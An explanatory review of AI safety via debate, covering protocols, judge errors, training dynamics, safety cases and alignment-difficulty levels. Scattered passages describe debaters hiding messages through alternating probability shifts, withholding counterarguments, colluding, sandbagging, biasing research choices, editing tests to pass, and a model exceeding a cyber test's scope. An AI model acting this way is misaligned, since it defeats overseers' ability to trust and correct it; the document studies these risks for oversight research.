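*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) measured how far style alone can move a judge. In the study, 369 people each read one debate between AI systems about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used extra length, jargon, logical fallacies or an early claim meant to anchor the reader's opinion. These techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them, whether it was right or wrong. The team used only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so the figure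 doesn't describe typical debates. But nobody had trained the debaters to exploit these readers, and training might find stronger techniques.

### Letting Bob overrule the judge

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposes a defence against fixed errors when nobody knows where they are. It assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, measured over a distribution μ, which specifies how often each question comes up. Bob gets a new power:

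1. He chooses a rule that marks certain questions, which can make up at most a fraction ε of μ.
2. Whenever the debate puts a marked question to the judge, Bob can replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes.

If the assumption holds, an honest Bob can mark exactly the questions the judge gets wrong and correct the answers, but a dishonest Bob can also mark good answers and spoil them. With unlimited computing power on both sides, Alice can therefore win if and only if she has an argument that survives errors on any fraction ε of the questions. Suppose μ is spread evenly over the 99 caffeine studies and ε is 5 per cent. Bob can mark four studies, which leaves Alice with 62 of her 66, still a majority of the 99. If her argument needed all 99 studies, Bob could defeat it by marking one.

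The proposal depends heavily on the choice of μ. One option is the mix of questions people normally face. But trained debaters may steer towards strange, rare questions, and a judge who is right about 95 per cent of ordinary questions could be wrong about most of the strange ones. The other option is the mix of questions that trained debaters put to the judge. Overseers can observe this mix, but they still have to assume that the judge is right about most questions in it.

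Wei Dai, commenting on the post, raised the opposite problem with a broad distribution. Suppose the judge can say whether any computer program eventually stops, and Alice argues that one particular program does. The questions relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of all questions about programs, so Bob can mark every one of them. Unless Alice can prove her claim without the judge, she loses even when she is right. A broad μ therefore lets Bob veto almost anything, but narrowing it to limit him makes the assumption about the judge harder to justify.

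Wei Dai also asked how anyone could set ε without knowing the right answers. Irving replied that if people know μ, they can sometimes check a sample of answers with larger and more expert teams. Another option is to raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful tasks, then lower it slightly. Irving conceded that this second option "isn't amazing". It would set ε according to the system's progress on useful tasks, without evidence about how often the judge is wrong.

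Bob also can't write out his rule, because it has to cover every possible question. Irving suggests taking a snapshot of Bob at the start, called Cliff, and asking Cliff whether to reject each question as it comes up. The verifier restores the snapshot after every question to keep the answers consistent, and tests Cliff on random questions from μ to check that he doesn't reject too many. But Cliff would have to work out most of his strategy before the debate began. It is also unclear how much of the guarantee would hold if the debaters had limited computing power, since they could allow only for sets of errors that have an efficient description.

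### A model in which people make mistakes while checking

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) puts explicit limits on human error in a setting with one AI system and no opponent. The claims in this setting, unlike those in debate theory, are true or false whatever the person thinks, so a person can carry out a check incorrectly.

Their main example is a conference organiser reviewing a schedule that an AI system says has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, such as that no speaker is in two sessions at once, and checks requirements chosen at random against the original records. Two numbers describe each check:

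- q is the highest chance that a false claim passes when the organiser does the check correctly. If one of 20 requirements is broken, q is 95 per cent.
- c is the lowest chance that the organiser does the check correctly.

Suppose the judge carries out a check correctly with probability c, and a false claim passes a correct check with probability at most q. In the worst case, every incorrect check passes, so a false claim passes with probability at most 1 − c(1 − q). If c and q are both 95 per cent, this bound is 95.25 per cent.

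The organiser starts with a score of 1 and divides it by 0.9525 after each check that passes. One failed check ends the review, and the organiser accepts the claim if the score reaches 20. Zhang and colleagues prove that the chance of ever accepting a false claim is at most 1 in 20, however the AI system adapts its answers.

Reaching a score of 20 takes 62 checks. If the schedule has no conflicts and the AI system always cites the right records, the theorem guarantees only about a 4 per cent chance (0.95⁶²) of acceptance, because the organiser might wrongly reject a good schedule at any check. If the organiser does 99.9 per cent of checks correctly, 59 checks are enough and the guarantee rises to about 94 per cent. So a fallible checker can keep false claims out fairly easily, but it has to be very reliable to let true ones through.

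The model assumes that the limit c holds after every possible conversation, so even one designed to confuse the organiser can't steer them into more errors than c allows. This assumption is reasonable for comparing two times on a schedule, but much less so for deciding whether a study has a "clear" flaw. Zhang and colleagues ran simulations only with AI verifiers, so they have no estimate of c for people.

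### Debaters have to predict the judge

The theorems also assume that the debaters know what the judge will say. In doubly-efficient debate, they must predict the judge's answers, and in prover-estimator debate, Alice must know the right answer to every question the judge might settle.

If Alice predicts the judge poorly, honesty no longer gives her a better chance of winning than lying. With the judge who makes random errors 5 per cent of the time, an honest Alice who also mispredicts the judge's usual answer to one final question in 64 loses 6.4 per cent of debates. That is the lowest rate a lying Alice can achieve, so the overseer can't tell the two apart.

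In doubly-efficient debate, false answers can get through if Bob predicts the judge's decisions poorly, because he may challenge a step the judge will accept and miss one the judge would have rejected. The sensitivity-based protocol avoids this problem because Bob picks at random.

Accurate prediction has a drawback too. If Alice knows both the truth and the judge's mistake, she wins by repeating the mistake. (Even a small number of wrong verdicts can also disrupt learning, which the next section covers.)

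### Evidence from real judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found that people's accuracy on questions about little-known technologies rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after they read a debate. Results for AI judges ranged from a gain of about 10 points to a loss of about 25. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate improved a weak AI judge's score on coding and logic problems by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models, and had no clear effect in the other two. Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims.

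An error rate of about 42 per cent after a debate is far above the 5 per cent in the calculation, but the two figures measure different things. These judges read an entire debate and decided the main question, whereas the judge in the theorems answers one small question at the end. The experiments therefore can't refute the theorems. They can't supply the missing error rate either, because neither study trained debaters to find questions the judge gets wrong. Carro and colleagues note that their debaters argued fixed, assigned statements, so their results concern average cases rather than the worst ones a debater could reach. To measure the relevant rate, researchers would have to train debaters under one of the protocols and then test the judge on the final questions those debaters choose.

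## Whether training produces the behaviour the theorems describe

A debate theorem identifies the best way to play, but training works by trial and error. After each batch of debates, training adjusts a model's weights to make the model's behaviour in the debates it won more likely. Whether this leads to honest play depends partly on the kind of equilibrium in the theorem.

### What each equilibrium requires

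In the sensitivity-based protocol, an honest Alice with a suitable argument wins against every Bob, so training gives her no incentive to become dishonest. But lying would be rewarded just as much if Bob never caught it, so Alice also needs an opponent who follows the protocol. Where this Bob's odds are simple to calculate, a developer could write him as an ordinary program and train only Alice. This makes it plausible that the protocol will be easier to train than prover-estimator debate, as Li and colleagues expect, though they report no training experiments.

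Prover-estimator debate requires Bob to have adapted to the current Alice. Once he has corrected his estimates for functions that handle dates, she may start to exploit his mistakes about functions that handle currencies. If learning about currencies makes Bob forget some of what he learned about dates, Alice can switch back to dates, and the cycle can repeat. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she learns only from debates in which he is close to his best reply.

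### How many debates it takes to notice a lie

Even a good Bob can miss most lies. The reward gap, the difference between an honest Alice's average reward and a lying Alice's, can be as small as ρ⁻ᵈ, which is 1/64 when the sensitivity limit ρ is 4 and the debate has d = 3 levels. Training may then need an average of 64 dishonest debates to produce one in which lying lowers Alice's reward. In the other 63, she gets the same reward as she would for telling the truth. Each extra level multiplies the number of debates by four, so ten levels may take about a million.

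The debates don't have to be about the same question. If Alice tells the same kind of lie about 64 different questions, losing one debate can make her less likely to lie that way on all of them, provided the network processes the questions similarly.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a figure of about ρᵈ debates for their own protocol. This figure is too low if payoffs vary a lot from one debate to the next. In the ten-level tree of three-way majorities, the gap is about 1/58. If individual payoffs typically vary by 0.5, the average over 58 debates has a typical error of 0.07, nearly four times the gap. The gap is twice the typical error only after about 58², or 3,400, debates.

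### Detecting failure from Alice's payoff

In prover-estimator debate, an honest Alice would get an average payoff of v. If her average payoff is well below v, either training hasn't produced the honest strategy or the problem doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, so the developer shouldn't rely on her answers.

A high payoff for Alice is evidence that her answers are correct only if Bob is playing well. If her average payoff is 0.9v, Bob's payoff is within 1 per cent of v of what his best reply would get, and the slack in the theorem is also 1 per cent of v, then at least 88 per cent of her answers are correct. A developer can test Bob by freezing Alice and training him further, as Buhl and colleagues also suggest. If Alice's payoff then falls sharply, it was high only because Bob was weak.

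Measuring the payoff also takes many debates. An estimate with a typical error of a tenth of v takes about 84,000 if v is 1/58 and the variation is the same as before. Each debate ends in a question to the judge, so in practice a model that imitates the judge would have to answer most of these questions.

### Learning what the judge accepts

The results so far assume that the debaters know what the judge will say. Lechner and colleagues drop this assumption and treat debate as online learning, where a learner predicts one case at a time and gets feedback after each. In every round, a question arrives, Alice proposes an answer, the debaters exchange arguments, and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters know only a range of ways the judge might behave. Nobody tells them the correct answer, and their score is the number of wrong answers Alice proposes.

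In this setting, each debater's exact objective matters. If Alice is right every time and can prove it, Bob loses every debate whatever he does. If he cares only about his worst-case losses, he therefore has no reason to try. In one example, Alice has two arguments, only one of which is conclusive. If she uses the other, the judge sides with whatever Bob says. If Bob always agrees with Alice, there is a one in four chance that she starts with a wrong answer and the inconclusive argument, wins, and repeats the mistake forever.

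Lechner and colleagues propose that each debater instead minimise regret, meaning its losses beyond the unavoidable ones. Bob then contradicts Alice every time, and she makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average. They prove that the number of wrong answers never exceeds the two debaters' combined regret. Ordinary training probably wouldn't produce a Bob as passive as the one in the example, since it rewards him for the debates he wins.

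Another example is meant to show that opposed debaters can fail where cooperating ones succeed. One special question has a fixed answer, which the judge's verdict always reveals. The answer to every other question is "no", but Alice has to guess which of two arguments proves it, and the right guess follows no pattern. A good Bob beats her on half of these questions, so over T debates she can't guarantee a regret below T/2. An Alice who answers the special question by tossing a coin, and never learns from the verdicts, has a regret guarantee that is no worse, yet she is wrong half the time if that question comes up in every round. Cooperating debaters aim directly at correct answers and make at most one mistake.

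The paper's conclusion that learning can be impossible for opposed debaters is stronger than the example supports. An opposed Alice who remembered the first verdict would also make at most one mistake, but her worst-case regret would still be T/2, so worst-case regret doesn't distinguish her from the Alice who tosses coins.

Lechner and colleagues suggest exploring training with cooperating debaters. The cooperative model assumes that the debaters aim for the right answer, but debate sets AI systems against each other because nobody can assume this.

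### The cost of wrong verdicts

A few wrong verdicts can do great damage in this model. In ordinary online learning, the learner sees the answer after each prediction. If k of those answers are wrong, the best methods make about k mistakes, plus a term of order √(kL) + L, where L measures how hard the subject is to learn. If 1 per cent of the answers are wrong, the learner's own error rate eventually approaches 1 per cent.

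Let D be the lowest limit on mistakes that cooperating debaters can guarantee with a perfect judge and a deterministic strategy. Lechner and colleagues construct problems in which k wrong verdicts force on the order of kD mistakes. They also give a strategy that makes at most 16kD mistakes on average.

In the paper's construction, the answer to a question is either "no" or "yes", and if it is "yes", the judge accepts exactly one of 200 arguments as proof. Each debate tries two arguments, so with a perfect judge 100 debates are enough to find the answer, and D is 50. Now suppose the judge wrongly rejects the right argument the first ten times it comes up. The debaters then have to try each argument eleven times instead of once. By the paper's calculation, ten wrong verdicts in 2,000 debates (0.5 per cent) can make Alice give the wrong answer in about 500 of them (25 per cent).

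This happens because the errors fall on the verdicts that matter, as they might if a debater could steer the judge. Random errors at the same rate would do much less harm, since a second or third attempt would usually find the key.

### If the advantage is knowledge

Lechner and colleagues give another reason for putting learning at the centre of the theory. The extended Church–Turing thesis implies that an AI system can't solve problems that are intractable for every other computer. If AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, seems to solve such problems, it has probably learned what natural proteins are like. They conclude that an AI system's advantage over people probably comes more from what it has learned about the world than from its computing power.

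This objection is strong against the 2018 theorem as a model of real systems, but weaker against the later protocols, whose debaters need only feasible computation. A system that can carry out a billion-step plan has an advantage over a person even if every step is easy.

Learned knowledge can be hard to break into steps a judge can check. Buhl and colleagues warn that this may be especially true of judgements about which research is promising. If the argument trees get deeper as a result, the reward gap shrinks and honesty becomes harder to learn.

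### Learning in very large games

Two papers show that players can learn efficiently in enormous games, given certain help. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) treats debate as a repeated game in which a move can be any text of a given length. With texts of 1,000 bits there are N = 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible moves, far too many to list. A player's regret is how much more they would have earned by making the single best move every time. If both players' average regret approaches zero, their average play approaches an equilibrium.

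The players have an optimiser that finds the best move against everything the opponent has done so far. Even with this optimiser, an efficient algorithm can have regret that grows like √N. A known algorithm reduces the regret over T rounds to about √(T ln N) if the optimiser adds random noise to each move's score before choosing. The paper's new algorithm also limits the regret from not replacing one particular move with another. In the paper's small debate experiments, adding noise improved the results in some settings.

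For 2¹⁰⁰⁰ moves and a million debates, the formula gives an average regret of about 0.026 per debate, ignoring constants. This exceeds the reward gap of 1/58 in the earlier example, so the players could have this much regret and still lie. Reducing the regret to a tenth of the gap would take about 230 million debates. The existence of the optimiser is also a very large assumption, since finding the best reply among all possible texts is most of what training has to achieve.

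*The Hidden Game Problem* (Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan, 2025) studies games in which a small, unknown set of moves consistently earns higher payoffs than the others, and gives efficient algorithms for finding and using that set. Honest strategies might form such a set in debate, though their advantage can be as small as ρ⁻ᵈ. Lechner and colleagues note that both papers fix the payoffs in advance and assume that the answer at equilibrium is correct. Neither paper covers debaters who still have to learn what the judge accepts.

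### From a theorem to a safety case

In the safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketch, an AI agent does research in an offline datacentre for 12 hours, replacing one to two weeks of human work. It sends back a paper, and the developers then reset the datacentre. The developers want to show that the agent can't sabotage the research. The table lists the links in the argument and the support for each:

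| Link | What has to be true | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Near equilibrium, Alice's answers are mostly correct | Proved for stable arguments whose sub-claims Alice can answer |
| No obfuscation | A false argument doesn't pay just because nobody can find its flaw | Proved for the two newest protocols |
| Stability | Real research questions have stable arguments | No evidence offered |
| Good human input | The judge is reliable on the questions that come up | Needs experiments |
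| Convergence | Training can reach the equilibrium | Weak evidence |
| Exploration guarantees | The debaters aren't leaving high rewards unclaimed | No known method |
| Online training | The error rate stays low in use | Follows if the reward is sound and updates are frequent |
| Low stakes | A limited number of errors can't cause serious harm | Needs analysis of each deployment |

The evidence for convergence is that algorithms can quickly solve Stackelberg games whose strategies fit in a table. Buhl and colleagues say this leaves a lot of uncertainty, because debate strategies don't fit in one.

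Exploration guarantees are necessary because training can reward only what a model tries. If a debater never tries a strong counterargument, perhaps deliberately, training can converge without finding better play. One idea is to have a trusted model attempt the same debate many times and see whether its best attempt earns more reward than the debater did. Buhl and colleagues like this approach because it tests for missed reward and doesn't require a definition of scheming. They don't yet know how to make such a guarantee robust.

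They expect random errors in human input to average out over training and worry only about systematic ones. The result about wrong verdicts doesn't contradict this, because the errors in that result aren't random.

Training continues while the system is in use. The agent's answers and actions all go to debate, and the developers update the model at regular intervals. A separate copy, trained as a checker, debates the finished paper several times, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every time. Repeating the debate gives little protection against steerable errors by the judge.

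The last step of the argument depends on how many bad actions sabotage would take. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions in a run and 95 per cent of them are right, which leaves 500 wrong. Buhl and colleagues assume that the agent chooses its errors to do as much damage as possible, so the argument holds only if sabotage takes more than 500 bad actions. This is demanding, because one faked dataset could ruin a paper, and it makes the argument rely heavily on the final check. Where a single error could be catastrophic, the argument fails, because retraining would come too late.

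### Correct answers that still do harm

The safety case limits the number of wrong answers, but a system can also do harm while answering correctly. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of an AI system arguing, correctly, that a bridge is unsafe. The system can choose its evidence so that the reader also comes to believe that neglected maintenance caused the damage, even though nobody asked about the cause.

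They study a simple version of this in doubly-efficient debate with a varying judge, where Alice states a probability at every step. She raises each probability slightly if some hidden fact is true and lowers it slightly if the fact is false. If K, the measure of how much small errors matter, is 1, she can shift each probability by nearly 1/2,400 and still win about as often as an honest Alice. The information the transcript reveals grows with the number of steps times the square of the shift. At that size, revealing one yes-or-no fact takes roughly six million steps, ignoring constants. The leak is slow, but the calculation doesn't measure the effect of selecting evidence, which is the more worrying part of the bridge example.

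As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let Bob object when Alice's figures drift in one direction over many steps. A window of 10,000 steps catches shifts as small as 1/15,000 but gives the verifier more to check. Alice could get round this by alternating upward and downward shifts, so that the drift cancels out but anyone who knows the pattern can still read the message. Holland and colleagues acknowledge that their remedy limits only the strategy they studied.

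A related problem arises when a question has many correct answers and the system always picks one that serves some other purpose. Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving discuss this in a 2025 post, *Unexploitable search*, and call the choices that the reward leaves open "free parameters". Buhl and colleagues give the example of a research paper that contains only true statements but frames them misleadingly. They also worry about choices that are harmless individually but harmful together. Debating every step of the research would catch some of these problems, but not necessarily all.

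Suppose a research agent makes 1,000 decisions, each among eight equally sound experimental designs. If it always picks the design most likely to make systems like itself look safe, it can bias the research programme without making any error that debate would penalise.

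## Which levels of alignment difficulty the assumptions fit

How useful a debate theorem is depends partly on how hard it is to align AI systems, meaning to get them to behave as people intend. Nobody knows how hard that is. Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, has described a spectrum of difficulty from very easy to impossible, and Sammy Martin's *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023) turns it into a scale. Each level corresponds to the technique that would be sufficient to align AI systems powerful enough to transform society.

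| Level | What would be enough |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary training, without reckless goals |
| 2 | Human feedback in a wide range of situations |
| 3 | Constitutional AI, in which AI systems simulate human feedback |
| 4 | Scalable oversight |
| 5 | Scalable oversight that AI systems help to improve through research |
| 6 | Oversight that also uses interpretability tools to look inside the system |
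| 7 | Experiments on dangerous systems that people can still contain |
| 8 | A theory, worked out in advance, of how AI systems generalise |
| 9 | A replacement for deep learning |
| 10 | Nothing |

Martin puts scalable oversight at level 4 and names debate at level 5. From level 4 upwards, a system that gets perfect ratings from people has probably learned to predict what they will approve of, true or not. From level 8 upwards, systems undergo a "sharp left turn", a sudden gain in capability that makes earlier methods stop working. Martin presents the order as a personal attempt and notes that researchers disagree about which technique fixes which failure. Interpretability might be easier than scalable oversight, though it is higher on the scale.

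Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing techniques such as human feedback and Constitutional AI are already largely sufficient. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is possible but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, so nobody should build one. Anthropic counts debate among its methods for scalable oversight but doesn't assign it to a scenario. It says improving techniques like Constitutional AI could achieve a lot in "medium-easy" cases, while interpretability seems the most promising approach in "medium-hard" ones. Debate probably belongs with the medium-easy cases, which correspond roughly to Martin's levels 4 and 5.

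### Matching the assumptions to the levels

Neither source discusses the assumptions behind the debate theorems. The table matches these assumptions to Martin's levels based on what a system at each level would do in a debate.

| Assumption | Levels 1–5 | Levels 6–7 | Levels 8–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable arguments exist | Depends on the question | Depends on the question | Unknown, since the system may reason with concepts people lack |
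| The debaters know the answers | Yes, within their abilities | Yes, within their abilities | Yes, within their abilities |
| The judge is right on small questions | Plausible, but needs testing | Doubtful if the system searches for the judge's mistakes | No reason to expect it |
| Training makes the debaters play to win | Plausible | Perhaps during training, but they may stop when it matters | No |
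| A small share of errors is tolerable | Yes, if people can undo the damage | Only if a few well-chosen errors can't do serious harm | No |

At levels 1 to 3, the theorems may apply, but simpler methods are enough. The theorems matter most at levels 4 and 5, where people can no longer judge the work without help but better feedback would still fix the problem.

The first two assumptions have little to do with how well a system is aligned. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a majority vote over them is equally stable no matter who presents it. Whether a debater can evaluate each study depends on the debater's abilities, and a more capable system may do better.

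A system that hides its real aims has reason to debate well during training, because losing would lead the developers to change it. It may give correct answers for as long as it expects them to affect its training. But it might give a wrong answer on the one occasion when doing so would achieve something that retraining can't reverse.

### When a good average is enough

The guarantee for prover-estimator debate limits only Alice's average error, so her mistakes could all fall on one kind of question. This is acceptable if no single answer can do much harm. Buhl and colleagues take their definition of a low-stakes setting from Paul Christiano. Let c be the most that one bad decision can cost, and let k be the number of decisions the system makes before the developers retrain it. With a perfect training objective, the total loss over T decisions, compared with an aligned system, can be kept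 to about

c × k × √T.

Suppose a bad decision costs at most £100 and the developers retrain after every 100 decisions. Ignoring constants, the formula gives a loss of £10 million over a million decisions, or £10 per decision. Over 100 million decisions, the loss falls to £1 per decision because the system keeps learning from its mistakes. The formula offers no protection if one decision could cost £1 billion, because it would then allow an average loss of £100 million per decision over the first million.

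The October 2026 protocol of Li and colleagues gives a separate guarantee for each question, so the overseer can put more effort into the important ones. In the earlier example with a sensitivity limit of 4 and three levels, 191 debates reduced the chance of a false answer surviving to 5 per cent, and 878 would reduce it to one in a million. An overseer could therefore hold 878 debates before approving a dangerous decision and far fewer before a routine one.

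However, "worst case" here covers only the question and Alice's strategy, and the guarantee still assumes a perfect judge. If the judge has an independent 1 per cent chance of getting each final question wrong, an honest Alice has about a 1 in 7,000 chance of winning all 878 debates. The overseer would have to allow some losses, which would weaken the test. The guarantee also covers only what Alice says in the debate, so it doesn't stop her from copying files or attacking a server during the debate.

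Irving describes two extreme worlds in a 2025 talk that Edmund Lau wrote up as *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*. In "Adversaria", AI systems exploit every gap in their oversight, so a single gap can be fatal. In "Basinland", training tends to pull a system towards good behaviour once it is close enough, so imperfect methods can work in combination. An average-case guarantee is useful in Basinland, but in Adversaria the guarantee has to hold in the worst case and cover the judge and the computer system as well as the argument.

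### Does debate fit only the middle levels?

Martin's definitions give a strong reason to think that no theorem about the quality of feedback can show that debate is sufficient at level 6. A debate judge sees what the debaters write but not what is going on inside them, so even a perfect debate protocol provides perfect feedback only on behaviour. At level 6, deceptive systems arise even when that feedback is perfect.

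This is right if debate is supposed to align a system on its own. But the techniques on Martin's scale are cumulative, and the interpretability tools at level 6 support overseers who already use the methods of levels 4 and 5. Irving makes a similar point in his talk. Debate can fail because a system learns too slowly or finds a shortcut that generalises badly, and interpretability tools might reveal this. People still have to judge which behaviour is good, and debate could help them do that.

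Developers can also use debate to check individual answers from a system they don't trust. They can do this without claiming anything about what the system wants, so Martin's definition of level 6 doesn't rule it out.

### Do the guarantees hold however capable the AI is?

The mathematics offers some support for the more ambitious view that debate could work even when the debaters are vastly more capable than people. The 2018 theorem allows debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge with very little. In doubly-efficient debate, Bob can point to a dishonest Alice's error even if she has unlimited computing power. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, the chance of catching a lie depends on the sensitivity limit and the number of levels, but not on Alice's intelligence. If the judge only has to look up a version number, it shouldn't matter how far the debaters' abilities exceed people's.

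A less capable judge needs smaller questions, which adds levels to the debate, but the extra work can be modest. Suppose each claim splits into 99 sub-claims, each 99 times easier to judge than the claim above it. A judge who can only handle questions that are 99 times easier then needs one more level. If the sensitivity limit is 4, the number of debates rises about fourfold, but if every sub-claim is essential, it rises 99-fold.

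A more capable Alice may also be better at finding small questions the judge gets wrong. The mathematics leaves this out, because in the theorems the judge's answers don't depend on how persuasive she is. Irving gives an example from the game of Go in an interview that Reed recorded for 80,000 Hours on 29 June 2026. A Go program that trains for long enough against an opponent of fixed strength learns tricks that beat that opponent, then loses badly to a strong player. Human judges also have roughly fixed abilities. Debate gives them easier questions, which helps, but training still rewards any trick that works on them.

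Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for a system only slightly more capable than people, and they exclude questions that involve value judgements. The guarantees hold however much computing power the debaters have, but they apply to real debates only if the judge's error rate stays low as the debaters get better at persuasion. Nobody has measured that error rate for systems far beyond human ability.

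### What if the debaters don't play to win?

A more pessimistic view is that at the hardest levels, the assumption that training works fails before any of the others. At level 7, systems routinely defeat oversight, for instance by changing their internal processes so that interpretability tools don't detect them. Such a system could hold back a strong counterargument to prevent training from reinforcing it. Alice and Bob might also cooperate if they are copies of the same network. The theorems describe the best way to win the debate, so they don't apply to players with other goals. Buhl and colleagues accept this limit, since their bound on bad outputs holds only if the model doesn't deliberately underperform in training.

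The objection is decisive for prover-estimator debate, which needs an estimator, Bob, who has adapted to the current prover, Alice. If Bob cooperates with Alice, he can let her score highly while she gives false answers.

The protocol of Li and colleagues is less vulnerable, because an ordinary program can play Bob when the sub-claims combine by a simple vote. If people have checked that each split is valid and the judge answers correctly, Alice can't lie without the usual risk of exposure, however she was trained. If she deliberately plays badly, she loses debates and the developers don't get a useful answer. The judge is likely to fail first, because Alice can still look for false claims that people will accept.

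From level 8 upwards, the order hardly matters. A system that can escape its developers' control doesn't need to win a debate.

### The present level

In 2023 Martin thought that GPT-4 probably needed level 2 or 3 techniques and that its successors might need level 5. Evidence from 2026 doesn't show which level applies now. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the company's models up to July and argues that they are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities or severe unnoticed misalignment. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

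METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of the report in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but made no redactions. Such a review can test the company's reasoning but adds no new measurements of the models. Even if the risk is low, that may be because the models can't yet do much harm. In that case, the low risk would be little evidence about the techniques that stronger models will need.

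In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from automated research was low, but thought that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold in July. This is relevant to level 5, where AI systems do research on their own oversight.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also gives direct evidence of bad behaviour. It describes tests in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the usual cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. This suggests that current training doesn't fully prevent even bad behaviour that people can see in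 a transcript. The tests don't show whether better feedback would fix the problem, which is the question that separates levels 4 and 5 from level 6.

Better test results wouldn't necessarily show how difficult alignment is. Anthropic warned in 2023 that if a model passes very hard tests, it could be because alignment is easy or because the model has learned to appear aligned. *How difficult is AI Alignment?*, a 2024 follow-up to Martin's scale, adds that alignment gets harder to verify at higher levels of difficulty.

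Debate researchers don't think scalable oversight is ready. In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau calls existing methods inadequate even for systems that aren't deceptive. Irving told 80,000 Hours that there was still no good solution to obfuscated arguments, and that current models can manage only a few turns of debate before their accuracy collapses. The newer protocols prevent obfuscated arguments from succeeding, but only by also rejecting sound arguments that are delicate.

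Irving's new nonprofit, Resolution, is therefore pursuing several approaches. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Irving lists learning theory, scalable oversight, complexity theory, agent foundations (the mathematics of goal-directed systems), philosophy and "personas" (the groups of related character traits that models pick up from human writing). Resolution doesn't expect all of them to work. It plans to use AI systems heavily, especially for theory, because proofs are easier to check than most other research. Irving would also count finding an obstacle that shows a method can't work as a success.

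### An AI agent's code change

Suppose an AI agent rewrites a company's payment software, changing 20,000 lines across 400 functions. The company wants to know if it can use debate to decide whether to accept the change.

The form of the problem depends on the exact claim. "This change has a bug" is ideal for debate because one failing input proves it. "This change has no serious bug" requires all 400 functions to be right, so its sensitivity is 400. If only one function were bad and the overseer picked a function at random for each debate, the overseer would need 1,197 debates for a 95 per cent chance of finding it. Checking all 400 functions would be quicker.

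Overlapping tests make an argument more stable, but they are weak evidence that there is no deliberate back door. If one particular 64-bit number unlocks every account, a million random tests have about a 1 in 18 trillion chance of including it. The agent also must not control the tests, because AI systems sometimes edit tests so that they always pass, as Li and colleagues note.

That leaves doubly-efficient debate, where Alice has to write out her whole argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say this would require complete documentation of how and why every piece of the code works. At 50 steps per line of code, the argument would be a million steps long, which a model could write in a few hours.

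The debaters probably have enough computing power for this, because Bob only has to check the steps one at a time. But the rules have to put the burden of proof on Alice. Suppose her code grants access to anyone who enters a password with a certain cryptographic hash. Bob may be unable to find the password, so he would lose if he had to demonstrate a break-in. If Alice instead has to prove that no unauthorised person can get in, he can point to the hash check and say she hasn't shown that nobody else can pass it.

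The judge's errors are a bigger problem. If an engineer answers 299 randomly chosen questions without a mistake, the company can be 95 per cent confident that the engineer's error rate on such questions is below 1 per cent. But a dishonest Alice needs only one false step that the engineer will accept, and she can choose where to put it. If the engineer would misjudge one step in 10,000, an argument with a million steps gives Alice about 100 places to put it. Machine-checked proofs can remove many of these human judgements, but people still have to decide what the payment software is supposed to do.

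Training is the weakest part. Li and colleagues' protocol can use a simple program as Bob, but this claim is too delicate for that protocol, so Bob has to find the flaw himself and be willing to report it. The company can plant bugs to see whether he reports them, and train him further against a fixed Alice to see whether he improves. These tests would reveal a weak Bob, but they could miss one who recognises them and stays silent about a real back door.

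The company should use debate to look for bugs, and reject the change whenever Bob produces a failure that an ordinary computer can reproduce. Such a failure is good evidence whatever the debaters' motives. If Bob and the judge have passed their tests and Bob finds nothing, that result can justify a trial release of parts whose errors do little harm and are easy to reverse. That result isn't enough for the code that authorises payments or controls access, where one hidden flaw could cause a large loss before anyone retrained the agent. For that code, the company needs machine-checked proofs of the essential properties and people who have reviewed what those proofs guarantee.
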